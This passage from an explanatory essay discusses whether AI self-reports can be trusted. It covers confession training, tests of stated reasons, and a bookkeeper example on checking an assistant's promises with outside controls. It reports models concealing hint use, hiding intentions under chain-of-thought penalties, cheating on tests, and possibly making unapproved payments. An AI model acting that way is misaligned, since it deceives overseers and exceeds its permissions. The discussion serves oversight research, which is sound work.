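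Training that rewards only good results does not reward a model for disclosing how it got them. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that led them to exploit hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Penalizing a model for the content of its chain of thought can be worse. Davies and Bearman warn that this may teach the model to hide its intentions without changing its behavior.

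In 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to make *confessions*. After answering, the model writes a separate account of where it fell short. The reward for this account depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating and receives more for admitting it. If the admission reduced the earlier reward, training would discourage the model from confessing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* lists this among several studies in which fine-tuning made models better at putting internal information into words.

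A model can confess only what it has registered. An assistant that knows it skipped a failing test can learn to say so, but even an honest assistant can't report the effect of the word "audit" if it has no information about that effect. The training may also teach a model to confess more often in general. Suppose that in the earlier example the assistant came to admit 60% of its guesses instead of 20%, but also reported guessing in 10% of the cases where it hadn't, up from 1%. Its reports of guessing would then be right only 40% of the time, down from 69%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed guess is compared with a false alarm.

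The people who train the model also need a way to tell which confessions are honest. This is fairly easy when the model confesses to skipping a test, because that leaves a record, but much harder when it gives a reason for its behaviour. *Position* (2026) suggests a reward that might work for stated reasons. A researcher rewrites the question to change the factors presented as decisive in the chain of thought, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implied. The model would be rewarded for consistency, so nobody would have to know the true reason in advance.

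### Checking a statement before relying on it

Suppose an AI assistant writes to a bookkeeper: "I used a program because the list had more than fifty invoices. I'm 90% sure the total is right, and I won't pay any supplier without asking you." She should first separate the message into an explanation, a statement of confidence that she can treat as a forecast, and a promise.

Next, she needs a measure of each that doesn't come from the assistant. For the explanation, she can use the test from *Position* and send lists of 45 and 55 invoices, with everything else the same. If the assistant writes a program for both, the length of the list wasn't the reason. For the forecast, she can check a sample of its past totals. For the promise, she can set up a practice account with an overdue bill and an impatient supplier, and see whether the assistant pays. Asking the assistant whether it is sure of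 its reason or means its promise only produces more self-reports.

She should record the results for each kind of work separately. Suppose that when the assistant says "90% sure", it is right about 95 of 100 domestic invoices but only 60 of 100 invoices in foreign currencies. If she used one average for both, she would check too many domestic invoices and too few foreign ones. She will also have to repeat the checks when the developer releases a new model, because DeepSeek's two models differed by 15 percentage points in Young's test.

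If a statement fails its test, she can stop relying on it and still use the assistant. A second program can recompute the foreign totals, and a log can record what the assistant did, though not why. Even if the assistant made no payments in a hundred practice runs, the failure rate for its promise could still be as high as about 3%, which is too high if one mistaken payment could empty the account. She can have the bank refuse any payment she hasn't approved, so that little depends on the assistant's promise or its self-knowledge. The outside system that sharply reduced failures in MIRROR was the same kind of constraint.
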